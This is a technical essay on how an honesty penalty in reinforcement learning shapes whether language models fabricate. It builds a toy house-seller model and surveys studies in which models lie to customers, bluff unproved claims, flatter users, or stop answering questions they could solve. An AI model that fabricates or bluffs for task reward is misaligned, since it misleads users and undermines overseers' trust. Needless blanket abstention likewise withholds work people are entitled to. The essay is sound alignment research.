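The formula has to use the average task reward of each behaviour, because the seller controls its own words but not the buyer's decision. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the exponential formula applies to complete episodes only if the environment is deterministic. Otherwise the formula would also reweight the buyers' decisions, as if the seller could pick the conversations in which an honest answer worked.

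Plotted against λ, p is a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and here runs downwards. It falls from 90% to 10% over a width of 2β·log 9, or about 4.4β. That is 0.22 for β = 0.05 and 0.044 for β = 0.01. The share of conversations with fabrications is then:

| λ | β = 0.05, reference lies 50% of the time | β = 0.01, reference lies 50% of the time | β = 0.05, reference lies 1% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
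| 0.2 | 99.8% | 100% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 98% | 100% | 36% |
| 0.4 | 88% | 100% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| 0.6 | 12% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 2% | 0% | 0% |

So the jump becomes a steep slope, which agrees with Xu's proof that rewarding randomness restores continuity. At λ = 0.5, where every mixture of H and L used to tie, the two scores cancel, so the seller lies exactly as often as the reference model.

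*Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes the same change in a model of training with unreliable checkers. Without regularisation, the probability of bad answers ends at 0 if the checker is better than chance and at 1 if it is worse. With any positive β, it settles at a single value in between, which can be very close to 0 or 1 when β is small.

### Where the slope lies and how steep it is

A smaller honesty penalty is enough when the reference model rarely lies. If it lies 1% of the time, the midpoint of the slope moves from 0.50 to about 0.27 at β = 0.05. At λ = 0.4 the seller then lies in only 7% of conversations, although L has the higher score. But at the same λ, lying becomes more common than honesty once β drops below about 0.022, and at β = 0.01 the seller lies in more than 99% of conversations. A developer who loosens the regularisation to improve task performance could therefore undo the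 effect of the honesty penalty without changing λ.

GX-Chen and colleagues show such a reversal in a small simulation with two good answers. One has a reward of 0.75 and the other a reward of 1.0, but the reference model gives the second about a seventh as often as the first. Their formula predicts that the preference will flip at β = 0.132, and in the simulation it flipped between 0.15 and 0.10.

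They describe β = 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that value, if two answers are equally likely under the reference model, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better one more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. For the house seller, the whole drop from 90% to 10% would happen within a λ range of 0.0044, which is in practice a jump. Hitting a deception score between 0.35 and 0.45 would require setting λ to within a range of about 0.0004. The sharpness depends on the size of β relative to the rewards, so multiplying every task reward and λ by ten sharpens the switch as much as dividing β by ten. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that the pressure towards a single outcome comes from maximising expected reward, and that KL regularisation only opposes it.

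The reference model also has to stay fixed. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) analyses a training step that penalises the policy for moving away from its current version. In the paper's example with two possible outputs, each step adds the same amount to the log-odds of the higher-scoring one, whose probability therefore approaches 1. For the house seller, t such steps at β have the same effect as one step at β/t. If a developer trains to the optimum at β = 0.05 for ten rounds, using each round's result as the next round's reference model, the effective β is 0.005.

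The policies along the slope also don't suit a developer who wants mild exaggeration, because they mostly mix honesty with fabrication. Suppose the reference model chooses H, E and L equally often. At β = 0.05, E's share is then at most about 6.5% for any λ. At λ = 0.5, the seller is honest in 47% of conversations, fabricates in 47% and exaggerates in 6%.

E is more common after training if the reference model already favours it. If the reference model exaggerates 90% of the time and splits the rest between H and L, the trained model still exaggerates in 55% of conversations at λ = 0.5 and β = 0.05, but in only 0.04% at β = 0.01. Regularisation can thus preserve a compromise that the weighted sum alone would never select, but only if the compromise was already common and β is fairly large.

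### Prompts that reward lying differently

So far, every buyer has responded like the average buyer. Buyers could instead differ in their gain g, with each visiting with probability 1 − g after an honest answer and always visiting after a fabrication. Buyers with g near 0 nearly always visit, while those with g near 1 rarely visit unless the seller fabricates. If gains are spread evenly from 0 to 1, an honest seller still gets half of the buyers on average and a fabricating seller gets all of them, so H and L have the same averages as before.

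Assume that the model can tell the buyers apart and answer each one differently. It then lies wherever g is greater than λ. Since a share 1 − λ of buyers have gains that large,

D = 1 − λ and R = 0.50 + (1 − λ²)/2 = 0.50 + D − D²/2

The deception score falls in a straight line as λ rises, even without regularisation. The front bulges towards high reward because the model lies only to the buyers on whom lying works best. At D = 0.40, the model brings in 82% of buyers, compared with 70% for the random mixture of H and L and 60% for E.

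In general, D at a given λ is the share of prompts whose gain exceeds λ. The average gain in each of these cases is 0.5, so H and L always have the same averages:

| Gains from lying | Deception score as λ rises |
| --- | --- |
| evenly from 0 to 1 | falls steadily from 1 to 0 |
| evenly from 0.4 to 0.6 | stays at 1 until λ = 0.4, then falls to 0 by λ = 0.6 |
| 0.2 for half the buyers, 0.8 for the other half | drops to 0.5 at λ = 0.2 and to 0 at λ = 0.8 |
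| 0.5 for every buyer | drops from 1 to 0 at λ = 0.5 |

A developer therefore can't tell from the averages of H and L whether tuning will be gradual. That depends on the distribution of the gains, or on the regularisation if that distribution is narrow compared with 4.4β.

For any single buyer, the behaviour still switches from honesty to fabrication at one value of λ. The average looks smooth because that value differs between buyers. At λ = 0.6 the model lies to the 40% of buyers who would be least likely to visit if they knew the truth, and who probably have the best reasons to stay away. A developer who would accept lies to a random 40% of buyers might object to lies to this group.

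The result also depends on whether the model can recognise which buyers have large gains. If the prompts don't indicate this, the model can only respond to the average gain of 0.5, and the jump returns.

### One setting for every prompt

A network may fail to treat prompts separately even when they contain the necessary information. In the extreme case, it has a single probability of lying, D, for every buyer. It can't lie more often to the buyers where lying gains more, so its lies add the average gain, 0.50, and R = 0.50 + 0.50D. The front is therefore straight, and D jumps from 1 to 0 at λ = 0.5 even though the gains range evenly from 0 to 1.

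For the front to bend the other way, lies have to support one another. Suppose the buyers are couples, and each partner talks to the seller in a separate conversation. They compare notes afterwards. If both heard the same fabrication, they believe it and come to the showing, and otherwise only half of the couples come. A network that lies in each conversation with probability D lies to both partners with probability D², so

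R = 0.50 + 0.50D²

This is the non-convex front from the earlier comparison of shapes. The penalised score, 0.50 + 0.50D² − λD, is a parabola in D that opens upwards, so its highest point between D = 0 and D = 1 is always at an endpoint. At λ = 0.5, a network with D = 0.40 scores 0.38, while networks with D = 0 and D = 1 both score 0.50.

Randomness alone doesn't guarantee a convex front, since this network already makes random choices but can't coordinate them across the two conversations. A larger network could coordinate them if it saw the surnames, for instance by always lying to couples whose names begin with certain letters. With D = 0.40, it would bring in 70% of couples instead of 58%. Assigning each couple at random to H or L would achieve the same result without a larger network.

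Regularisation helps this network much less than it helped the unrestricted seller. The KL penalty curves the objective downwards in D by β/(D(1 − D)), which is never less than 4β, while the reward curves it upwards by 1. The jump therefore disappears only when β is at least 0.25, where the downward curvature at least matches the upward curvature at every D. With an evenly split reference model and β = 0.05, the best D still drops from above 99.9% to below 0.1% at λ = 0.5. Even at β = 0.2, it drops from 86% to 14%. A more honest reference model changes the weight at which D jumps but doesn't soften the jump.

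*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) qualitatively predicts a related failure. When β is small and the network can't represent the ideal distribution of answers, training tends to concentrate on a few high-scoring outputs, because the network can represent those.

### Networks too small for all their tasks

The couples are invented, but limited networks can also have unreachable compromises in less contrived problems. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) studies networks that make predictions for k tasks from the same inputs. The tasks share a layer of q units, each task has its own output on top, and every operation is linear. If q is at least k, the network can do each task as well as a separate network could, so the front is a single point that any weights will reach. With fewer units, improving the shared layer for one task can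 make it worse for another.

Hu, Xian and colleagues proved that for q = 1 and q = k − 1, the attainable outcomes form 2^(k−1) curved surfaces. These surfaces can meet in a valley containing a balanced compromise that no weighted sum selects.

They also worked out when this happens for q = 1. Weighted sums reach the whole front if reversing the signs of any number of the tasks' best linear predictions can leave no two of them negatively correlated. Otherwise, given two technical assumptions about the front, weighted sums miss part of it. When the predictions are random and independent, with positive and negative values equally likely, this condition holds with probability 2^(−O(k²)), which shrinks very quickly as the number of tasks, k, grows.

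Two tasks always meet the theorem's condition, because reversing one sign turns a negative correlation into a positive one. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a dent when a small linear network has exactly two prediction tasks. Task reward and honesty in a language model each cover many kinds of prompt, which is more like having many tasks, but the developer adjusts only one weight and the training is not linear regression. In the theorem, tasks conflict only because the network is small, whereas lying to house buyers would increase sales however large the network was. Extra capacity could straighten out a dent in the seller's front, but it wouldn't produce a policy with the honesty of H and the sales of L.

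Hu, Xian and colleagues tested the theory on data from a robot arm, using a network with a single shared unit to predict three torques. The solutions from 100,000 random weightings clustered near the corners and edges of the front, where the network does well on only one or two of the tasks. Two versions of a method that looks for changes improving all tasks at once found balanced solutions in the middle. Choosing at random between trained networks also fills the gap, for the same reason as with H and L.

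*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022), an earlier and more practical comparison, found that simply adding up the task losses, with standard regularisation, matched or beat more complex methods on popular benchmarks, including some for reinforcement learning. This is compatible with the theorem, because a method can do well on a benchmark by finding one good compromise, while the theorem is about reaching all of them. Hu, Xian and colleagues accept empirical results of this kind and say that no theory yet explains them for modern networks.

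### The same losses with a different model

Degrave and Korshunova (2021) isolate the effect of the model in *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?*. They used gradient descent to minimise the sum of two losses, with an adjustable weight on the second. With the first model, changing the weight moved the solution along the front. They then changed how the model's parameters determine its output and kept the losses and the optimiser the same. With this second model, the solutions formed two clusters, one that neglected the first loss and one that neglected the second, and no weight produced a solution in between.

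The switch between clusters was gradual. At a given weight, some starting points led to one cluster and some to the other, and changing the weight changed the proportions. A developer who repeats a training run with different random seeds could likewise get a few honest models and a few deceptive ones at the same λ near λ*. Averaging their deception scores would give a smooth curve in λ that describes none of the models. In a follow-up post, Degrave and Korshunova calculated the weight from a target for one of the losses instead of guessing it. On the second model, some runs still ended far from the target.

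This is a toy problem with two losses and no language. The closest parallel in language models comes from Lu and Jiang, who trained several models to be accurate, concise and clear, using nine ways of combining the objectives. With nearly all of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell from its peak while its answers became shorter and clearer. Under the same training procedure, Qwen3-1.7B improved on all three objectives with most methods, and only the plain weighted sum sacrificed an objective. So the model made a large difference here too, but the two models differ in prior training as well as design. Lu and Jiang's own explanation is that training can stall at poor solutions, which can happen on a front of any shape.

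### Evidence that behaviours move together

A language model could resemble the seller that treats each buyer separately, resemble the seller with one setting, or fall somewhere in between. Most of the available experiments change the training data and then test the model on unrelated prompts, which shows whether a change in one kind of dishonesty comes with changes in others.

Narrow training can change a model's honesty on prompts very different from the training data. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on wrong answers to mathematics problems, bad medical advice or insecure code. They then tested it on MASK, which checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. On factual questions, the honesty score fell from 56.9 to 34.3 with the mathematics data and from 55.1 to 38.0 with the medical data.

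The effect was uneven, though. On MASK's disinformation prompts, the mathematics data had the opposite effect. On a second benchmark, the model trained on severely insecure code gave sycophantic answers, which tell users what they want to hear, 34.9% of the time, against 12.5% for a model trained on normal code. But its rate of evading honest answers fell from 30.4% to 17.1%, and its overall deception rate was only about two points higher. If a single honesty setting controlled both sycophancy and evasion, they would have moved in the same direction.

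Honesty can also spread. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), models that learned to admit simple errors became more honest about hidden objectives in situations far from the training data. Confessing in those tests often meant disobeying an instruction to keep the objective secret, so part of the improvement may reflect weaker obedience, as the paper acknowledges.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) gives more direct evidence of separate handling. It tested 18 models as customer-service agents in eight domains, such as airline refunds and debt collection. A neutral question first checked that the model could correctly identify what the customer was entitled to. The model then received a private business objective that favoured denying it, with no instruction to lie. Rates of false claims varied substantially between domains and between models,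 which would be unlikely if each model had one setting for all prompts. The study didn't measure how much a lie gained in each domain, so it can't show that models lied where the gain was greatest.

The same study also used the benchmark for training. Rewarding honesty lowered the rate of deception under the business incentive, but no business-oriented reward raised it by more than noise. If a small push could flip the model from honest to deceptive everywhere, the business rewards would probably have done so at least sometimes. However, they may have been too weak or too far from the switching point.

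Evidence from model internals is similarly mixed. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell true statements from false ones. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on one type of truth, such as facts about the world, worked well on others, such as logic or fiction, but was little better than chance at detecting sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all the types together detected every type well, so the model has a shared representation of truth alongside several specialised ones.

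A shared representation needn't control behaviour. Ying and colleagues found that altering the model's activity along the shared direction slightly weakened its preference for correct answers, while altering it along the specialised directions strengthened that preference. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports that what detects deception inside a model can differ from what controls it. Ying and colleagues found that sycophantic lying was closer to other falsehoods in base models than in the chat models made from them. Further training had apparently separated the two, so how much the behaviours share may depend on the training.

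Partial sharing of this kind could make groups of prompts switch together, so that D falls in several steps. Such sharing doesn't show that the front has a dent, because none of these experiments measured whether a lie earns more when the model tells other lies too. Without such increasing returns, even the seller with one setting has a straight front.

A developer could test for sharing by measuring deception separately on each kind of prompt at every λ. Suppose lying raises task reward by 0.2 on half the prompts and by 0.8 on the other half. A model that handles them separately becomes honest on the first half at λ = 0.2 and on the second at λ = 0.8, while a model with one setting for all prompts becomes honest on both halves at λ = 0.5.

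## What penalty sweeps on language models show

A model's behaviour can change abruptly between two penalty weights either because the policies in between are not best at any λ or because training failed to find the best policy for a given weight. A plot of behaviour against λ looks the same in both cases, but training one model at a series of penalty weights can sometimes tell them apart.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, ran a penalty sweep with a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. The average reward is the share of correct answers minus λ times the share of wrong ones. This is R − λD with the error rate in place of the deception score.

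These experiments show how training responds to a penalty weight, but not how often a model lies. A wrong answer is not necessarily deceptive, because the model may believe it. Abstaining is not necessarily honest either, because a model that answers "I don't know" to a question it can solve may be saying something false.

### The confidence threshold

Suppose the model's answer to a question has a probability p of being correct. Answering then earns, on average,

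p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only if

p > λ/(1 + λ)

The threshold is 50% at λ = 1, 83% at λ = 5, 91% at λ = 10 and 95% at λ = 20. For a question the model gets right with probability p, the best response switches from answering to abstaining at λ = p/(1 − p), which is 4 when p is 80%. If the questions vary in difficulty, the switch happens at different weights for different questions, so the overall change is gradual, as it was for house buyers with different gains from lying.

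Other experiments fix the penalty for an error at 1 and vary the reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied this reward, a, from −0.95 to 0.3. Answering then has the higher expected reward if 2p − 1 > a, which is the same threshold as with λ = (1 + a)/(1 − a). Mohamadi and colleagues use this conversion to calculate that the range covers λ from 0.03 to 1.86. It therefore leaves out the high weights at which they saw the most abrupt change. *TIAR* (2026) starts from λ = 1, where the threshold is 50%, and adjusts the abstention reward to the difficulty of each question.

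### A collapse on logic puzzles

In their main experiment, Mohamadi and colleagues used puzzles about an island where each inhabitant either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out who does which. They trained Qwen3-1.7B separately at λ = 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20, for 312 steps each.

At λ = 0, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. For λ between 1 and 5, Mohamadi and colleagues report errors below 2%, with abstention on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones. The 2% limit is approximate, because another of their results for λ = 1 has 77.5% correct answers and 19.5% abstentions, which leaves 3% errors. At λ = 10, errors were below 1%, and at λ = 20, the model abstained on every puzzle.

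They describe this as a progression from aggressive answering to caution, but their scores suggest a different reading of the last step. They evaluated each trained model at every λ. The model trained at λ = 0 scored 0.837 at λ = 0, where errors carry no penalty, and −2.36 at λ = 20. The model trained at λ = 10 scored 0.559 at λ = 20, where constant abstention scores 0.

So the same network could represent a much better policy for λ = 20, and the collapse was a training failure, not a property of the front. Mohamadi and colleagues don't draw this inference from their published scores, although they suggest that randomness and imperfect optimisation explain why some models score worse at the weight they were trained with than models trained with neighbouring weights.

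The comparison leaves out part of the training reward. Training subtracts 1.5λ, or 30 at λ = 20, for an answer that the grading program can't parse, for instance because it runs past 4,096 tokens. If the score of 0.559 leaves out this penalty, then the penalty would cancel it if 1.9% of all answers were unparseable. But unparseable answers became rare as training went on, so the inference probably holds.

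The run at λ = 10 nearly collapsed too. Near step 80 it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles. By step 300 it abstained on only 10% of them, but still on more than 95% of the hard ones. Someone who had stopped the run at step 80 would have recorded a collapse. The run at λ = 20 might also have recovered with more training.

The length limit may explain why abstention was so attractive early in training. Before training, the model exceeded the limit on about 25% of easy puzzles and 90% of hard ones. At λ = 20, the overlong attempts alone would lose the model an average of 7.5 points per easy puzzle, which it could avoid at once by abstaining.

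### A gradual change on mathematics problems

The same method had a more gradual effect on Qwen3.5-4B, which Mohamadi and colleagues trained on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems:

| λ in training | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 88.48% | 0.08% | 11.44% |
| 1 | 87.61% | 6.13% | 6.25% |
| 2 | 85.78% | 8.16% | 6.05% |
| 5 | 81.81% | 12.96% | 5.23% |
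| 10 | 62.85% | 34.39% | 2.75% |

In a rough check of the front, with correct answers on the vertical axis and wrong ones on the horizontal axis, the model trained at λ = 2 lies about 0.7 percentage points below the line joining its neighbours. Linear scalarization should not produce such a policy at any weight, but training at λ = 2 did. Scored at λ = 2, that model gets 0.737, while the model trained at λ = 1 gets 0.751. Training therefore seems to have slightly missed the best available policy, though a gap this small could be noise. In a separate evaluation without random sampling, the two scores were 0.749 and 0.753.

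Models trained on MATH could still collapse at higher penalties, despite the gradual change in this sweep. The sweep stopped at λ = 10, where the puzzle model had also ended up answering selectively. The MATH runs also started from a model that had already practised the answer format, so early attempts were less likely to be penalized for malformed answers. From the table, constant abstention would outscore the model trained at λ = 10 only when λ exceeds 62.85/2.75, or about 23. A complete collapse at λ = 20 would therefore be a training failure here too.

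Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on all five weights, stating the weight in each prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the weights, compared with 34 for the separately trained models. Changing the weight in such a model's prompt is therefore a poor substitute for training separate models.

### When abstaining on everything is reasonable

The same group trained Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, and the model again almost entirely stopped answering as λ rose. It answered 54% of questions at λ = 1, 21% at λ = 2 and 7% at λ = 5. At λ = 10 it abstained on 99.6%.

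This time, none of the other models would do better than abstaining on everything. The model trained at λ = 5 answered 6.31% of the questions correctly and 0.94% incorrectly, so at λ = 10 it would score 0.0631 − 0.094 = −0.031. The models trained at lower weights would score even lower. Mohamadi and colleagues point out that answering at λ = 10 requires 91% accuracy, while none of their medical models was right more than 87% of the time when it answered. A more selective model might find a few questions worth answering, but these results provide no evidence that training missed a much better policy.

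### How training gets stuck

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how a model can stop answering questions that it could get right. Suppose it answers with probability a, which training adjusts through the log-odds v = log(a/(1 − a)). The reward pushes v at a rate of

a(1 − a)·((1 + λ)p − λ)

The KL charge pulls v back towards its value v₀ in the reference model at a rate of

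β·a(1 − a)·(v − v₀)

Both contain the factor a(1 − a). At a = 0.001 it is about 250 times smaller than at a = 0.5, so training gives a model that has almost stopped answering very little push to start again, even on questions where answering would increase its expected reward. The logistic curve under KL regularisation describes the best policy, but training may take an extremely long time to reach it.

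If the model had a separate value of *a* for every question, *a* would never fall that far on the easy ones. The collapse requires that questions share parameters, so that losses on hard questions also lower *a* on easy ones, and that answering everything loses points on average.

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with trivia questions, mixed so that answering all of them would lose points. They tracked 500 questions that the model could answer well. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering one of these fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs, which differed only in their random seeds. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge. In a control that removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000.

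The average reward rises during such a collapse, because the model loses fewer points as it answers less. A developer who watches only the reward would see steady improvement. A single run with a 7B model also collapsed within ten steps, stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps and then began to answer again.

The puzzle run at λ = 20 met at least one of the conditions, since the model that answered nearly everything scored −2.36 at that weight. But the model in the puzzle run could reason before deciding whether to answer, while the models in the trivia experiment had to decide with their first token. The puzzle runs also had no KL penalty. The same mechanism is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for the puzzle collapse.

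The choice of algorithm also matters. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base ended up abstaining on all its training problems under a plain policy-gradient method. With the same abstention parameter value, the paper's own method reached a 21% success rate and a 58% abstention rate.

The training algorithm can also change the effective penalty. GRPO, a widely used method, samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. Its standard version divides the differences by the group's standard deviation. If only one response in a group is an answer and the rest are abstentions, this division makes training proceed as if λ were 1, whatever its actual value. Che and colleagues calculate that a developer who sets λ = 4.5 to get a threshold of 82% would get 50% in this case. Mohamadi and colleagues used a version without the division.

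### Sweeps in which the model can bluff

Bottman and Oblomkov study something closer to deception, because their models can earn a reward for an unjustified claim. Besides the code task, they used logic problems in which the model decides whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. Claiming that it follows earns b even without a valid proof, so the model is bluffing if it claims this when the goal doesn't follow. The honest answer earns r if the model also lists everything that does follow and a program accepts the list. If the program accepts a share p of such lists, the honest answer earns more on average when pr/b is above 1, as on the code task. Lowering b has the same effect as deducting a penalty from every unproved claim.

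They trained a 3B model at several ratios, always using the value of p from before training. At a ratio of 0.80, both seeds ended bluffing almost every time. At 0.93, one of two seeds ended mostly honest, and at 0.95 all four did. None of their runs with a ratio above 1 collapsed, on this task or any other.

Honesty survived at starting ratios slightly below 1 because the model got better at the honest task. At a starting ratio of 0.95, p rose from 0.77 to about 0.87 during training, which lifted the true ratio above 1. To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a control in which honest answers earned r at random, with probability equal to the original p, so getting better at the task earned no extra reward. All nine control runs below the threshold collapsed, whereas five of the nine matching runs with the real checker ended mostly honest. The switching point in this experiment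 therefore depends on what the model learns during training, whereas the switching weight calculated for the house seller assumed fixed rewards.

As on the logic puzzles, the honesty rate depends on when it is measured. The four seeds at 0.95 fell to between 6% and 48% honest answers, then recovered to 68–85% by step 160.

Final honesty also depended on the starting model. On a harder version of the task, the researchers first trained a model with a reward only for answers that the checker could verify, then switched to a payoff that favoured bluffing for the original model. Three seeds trained this way ended 78–82% honest, compared with 20–47% for three seeds in which the original model was trained with that payoff from the beginning.

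The evidence for hysteresis here is confounded because the first phase also raised p from 0.66 to 0.77. At the same payoff, this made the ratio 1.07 for the practised model, compared with 0.92 for the original, so honesty was more rewarding for the practised model. A clean test would need two models that are equally good at the honest task but differ in how often they bluff.

Too strong an incentive for honesty caused a different error. Bottman and Oblomkov raised the ratio to 3 on the code task, where a bluff means calling a buggy program correct. Their two code models then recognised most buggy programs but only 45% and 52% of the correct ones, down from 80% and 74% before training. Counting only bluffs would not have revealed this drop.

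The grader's reliability can also affect whether a model switches between deception and honesty. Cundy and Gleave (2025) found in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* that the trained policy shifted from deceptive to honest once detection was reliable enough.

### Small changes to several rewards

Xu tested sensitivity to the reward in Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a larger model that can process images as well as text. Training used three groups of prompts, on safety, human values and general tasks, each with its own reward model. Two runs differed only in a slight modification to the safety reward model, yet their results differed considerably across safety and human-value benchmarks not used in training. A third run used the first run's reward models but left out about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as safe or unsafe. Its results were also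 markedly different.

Xu interprets this as evidence that a small change in the reward can make the policy jump. The comparison doesn't establish this, because it doesn't include repeated runs with identical rewards and data. Xu notes elsewhere that training noise commonly produces variation between runs, and this could account for some of the differences. The size of the change to the safety reward model is also unknown. Even if that change caused the whole difference, comparing two reward models can't show whether behaviour jumps or changes steeply but continuously between them.

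### Diagnosing a jump

A developer who sees an honesty penalty produce an abrupt change can use four checks to find the cause. The easiest is to score every checkpoint (saved version of the model) at every λ. This requires R and D for each checkpoint, including ones from the middle of runs, but no further training. The comparison should also include simple policies, such as always abstaining, and the scores should include any other terms in the training reward, such as a penalty for malformed answers. If another checkpoint clearly beats a run's final model at that run's own λ, training failed to find the best policy, as it did on the logic puzzles. If none does, the abrupt change may come from the objective, though training could still have missed a better policy at every λ. The developer should confirm a winning score on fresh prompts, since the best of many noisy scores is likely to be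 too high.

A second check is to train two models at the same λ, one that starts out honest and one that starts out deceptive. The two should be equally good at the task at the start, and any KL penalty must use the same reference model for both so that the runs have the same objective. If both runs end in the same place, the starting point is not the cause of the jump. If they end in different places and one has a clearly lower score, that run is stuck. If the scores are nearly equal, λ is close to the switching weight and neither run has failed.

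The developer should also repeat each run near the switch with several seeds. If some seeds produce honest models and others deceptive ones at the same λ, the outcome depends on chance in training. If every seed switches between the same two values of λ, chance is not the explanation. But the objective may not be either, because training can fail in the same way each time, as it did in all three seeds of the trivia experiment.

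The remaining check is whether a known intermediate policy lies below the line joining the two extremes. The developer might obtain such a policy by fine-tuning a model on examples of mild exaggeration. For the house seller, E is 0.10 below the line from H to L. With 50 test conversations per policy, the standard error of that gap is about 0.08, which is too large to be sure that E is below the line. With 1,000, it is about 0.02.

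If the intermediate policy lies above the line, like B, it beats both extremes at the weight where they tie. A run at that weight that returns either extreme has not found the optimum, and better training could help. If the policy lies below the line, like E, no λ makes it optimal, so a developer who wants it has to change the objective rather than improve the training.

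## Objectives that reach the policies a weighted sum misses

A developer who wants E has to change what training maximises. Several replacements for R − λD make E the best of the three sellers. However, some of them no longer do so if the seller can randomise between behaviours, and some are much harder to train on than a weighted sum.

### A steeper charge for worse deception

The smallest change is to keep the weighted sum but have the grader square each episode's mark. E is then the best policy for λ between 0.476 and 0.625, even compared with mixtures of H and L.

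When the horizontal axis shows the average squared mark, E moves left to 0.16. E's height is 0.60, which is above the line from H to L (0.58 at that point), so E is now supported even though the seller's behavior hasn't changed.

The task rewards determine how steep the charge has to be. If the charge for E is a share c of the charge for L, E beats H when λ is below 0.10/c and beats L when λ is above 0.40/(1 − c). Some λ meets both conditions only if c is below 0.20, because E brings in a fifth of the extra buyers that L does (10 percentage points out of 50). Squaring the marks gives a c of 0.16, which is low enough, but raising them to the power 1.5 gives 0.25, which is too high. Cubing them gives 0.064 and makes E the best policy for any λ between 0.43 and 1.56.

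The wider range makes it easier to reach E but harder to get complete honesty, which now needs a λ above 1.56. Small lies also go almost unpenalized, since an episode with a mark of 0.1 receives a thousandth of the penalty for a full fabrication.

Squaring the marks hardly changes training, but it makes the grader matter more. Squaring has no effect on a yes-or-no flag, since 0 and 1 are their own squares. Inconsistent marks can also prevent E from being selected. If E's marks average 0.40 with a standard deviation of s, their squares average 0.16 + s², which exceeds 0.20 when s is more than 0.2. For example, if a grader gave half of E's episodes 0.1 and the other half 0.7, the marks would still average 0.40, but no λ would select E.

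### Distance from an ideal point

Chebyshev scalarization (often spelled Tchebycheff) replaces the sum with a maximum. The developer names an ideal outcome, usually one that no policy can reach, and measures how far each policy falls short of it on each objective. The score is the larger of the two weighted shortfalls:

C = max{ w(R* − R), (1 − w)(D − D*) }

Here R* and D* are the ideal values, w is the weight on task reward, and lower scores are better. For the house seller, R* = 1 and D* = 0. With w = 0.5, H scores 0.25, E scores 0.20 and L scores 0.50, so E wins, as it does for every w between 0.444 and 0.714.

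Outcomes with the same C lie on two lines that meet at a right angle, and this corner can reach into a dent in the front, where a straight line of outcomes with the same weighted sum can't. We can choose w so that the corner falls exactly on E. Any policy with a lower C would then be closer to the ideal than E on both objectives, so it would dominate E, and no policy does. This works for any policy on any front, provided the ideal point is better than that policy on both objectives.

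The maximum depends only on the larger shortfall, so it can produce ties with dominated policies. At w = 0.5, a seller that fabricates in every conversation but brings in only 90% of buyers scores 0.50, the same as L. Adding a small multiple of the ordinary weighted sum breaks such ties.

If the seller may randomise and the developer applies the formula to averages, E is again not the best policy. A seller that fabricates in a share p of conversations and is honest in the rest has weighted shortfalls of 0.25(1 − p) and 0.5p. The larger shortfall is smallest at p = 1/3, where both are 0.167, below E's 0.20.

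Chebyshev scalarization selects a single mixture, which the weighted sum never does. For any w, the optimal share of fabrications is w/(2 − w), which is 14% at w = 0.25, 33% at w = 0.5 and 60% at w = 0.75. A developer who accepts a mixture can therefore change the deception score gradually by tuning w.

Scoring each episode and then averaging brings E back, but only if the task reward of an episode is a graded figure, such as the buyer's stated probability of visiting. With w = 0.5, the scores are:

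| Policy | Formula applied to averages | Each episode scored, graded reward | Each episode scored, 1 for a visit and 0 for none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| E | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| two thirds H, one third L | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| L | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the last column, a conversation without a visit scores 0.50 whatever the seller said. A conversation with a visit scores 0 for H and 0.20 for E. E's extra visits don't make up for that difference, so H is the best policy, and no other w makes E the best. The squared penalty doesn't have this problem because it only adds up visits, and a random visit counts the same on average as a graded one.

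### Linear and Chebyshev learners compared

In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) tested both kinds of scalarization on Deep Sea Treasure, the grid in which a submarine trades time for treasure. They trained a simple learner with 11 evenly spaced weightings and repeated the experiment ten times. For comparison, they ran Pareto Q-learning, which uses no weights and stores, for each state and action, every combination of treasure and time that no other combination dominates.

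They also measured hypervolume, the area of the plot that the discovered policies dominate, counted from a fixed bad outcome:

| Method | Policies found, out of 10 | Hypervolume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| weighted sum | 2 | 777.7 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.3 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.8 |

The weighted sum found only the nearest and furthest treasures, as expected from the geometry. It still reached 97% of the maximum hypervolume, so a high hypervolume is poor evidence that a method has found the compromises.

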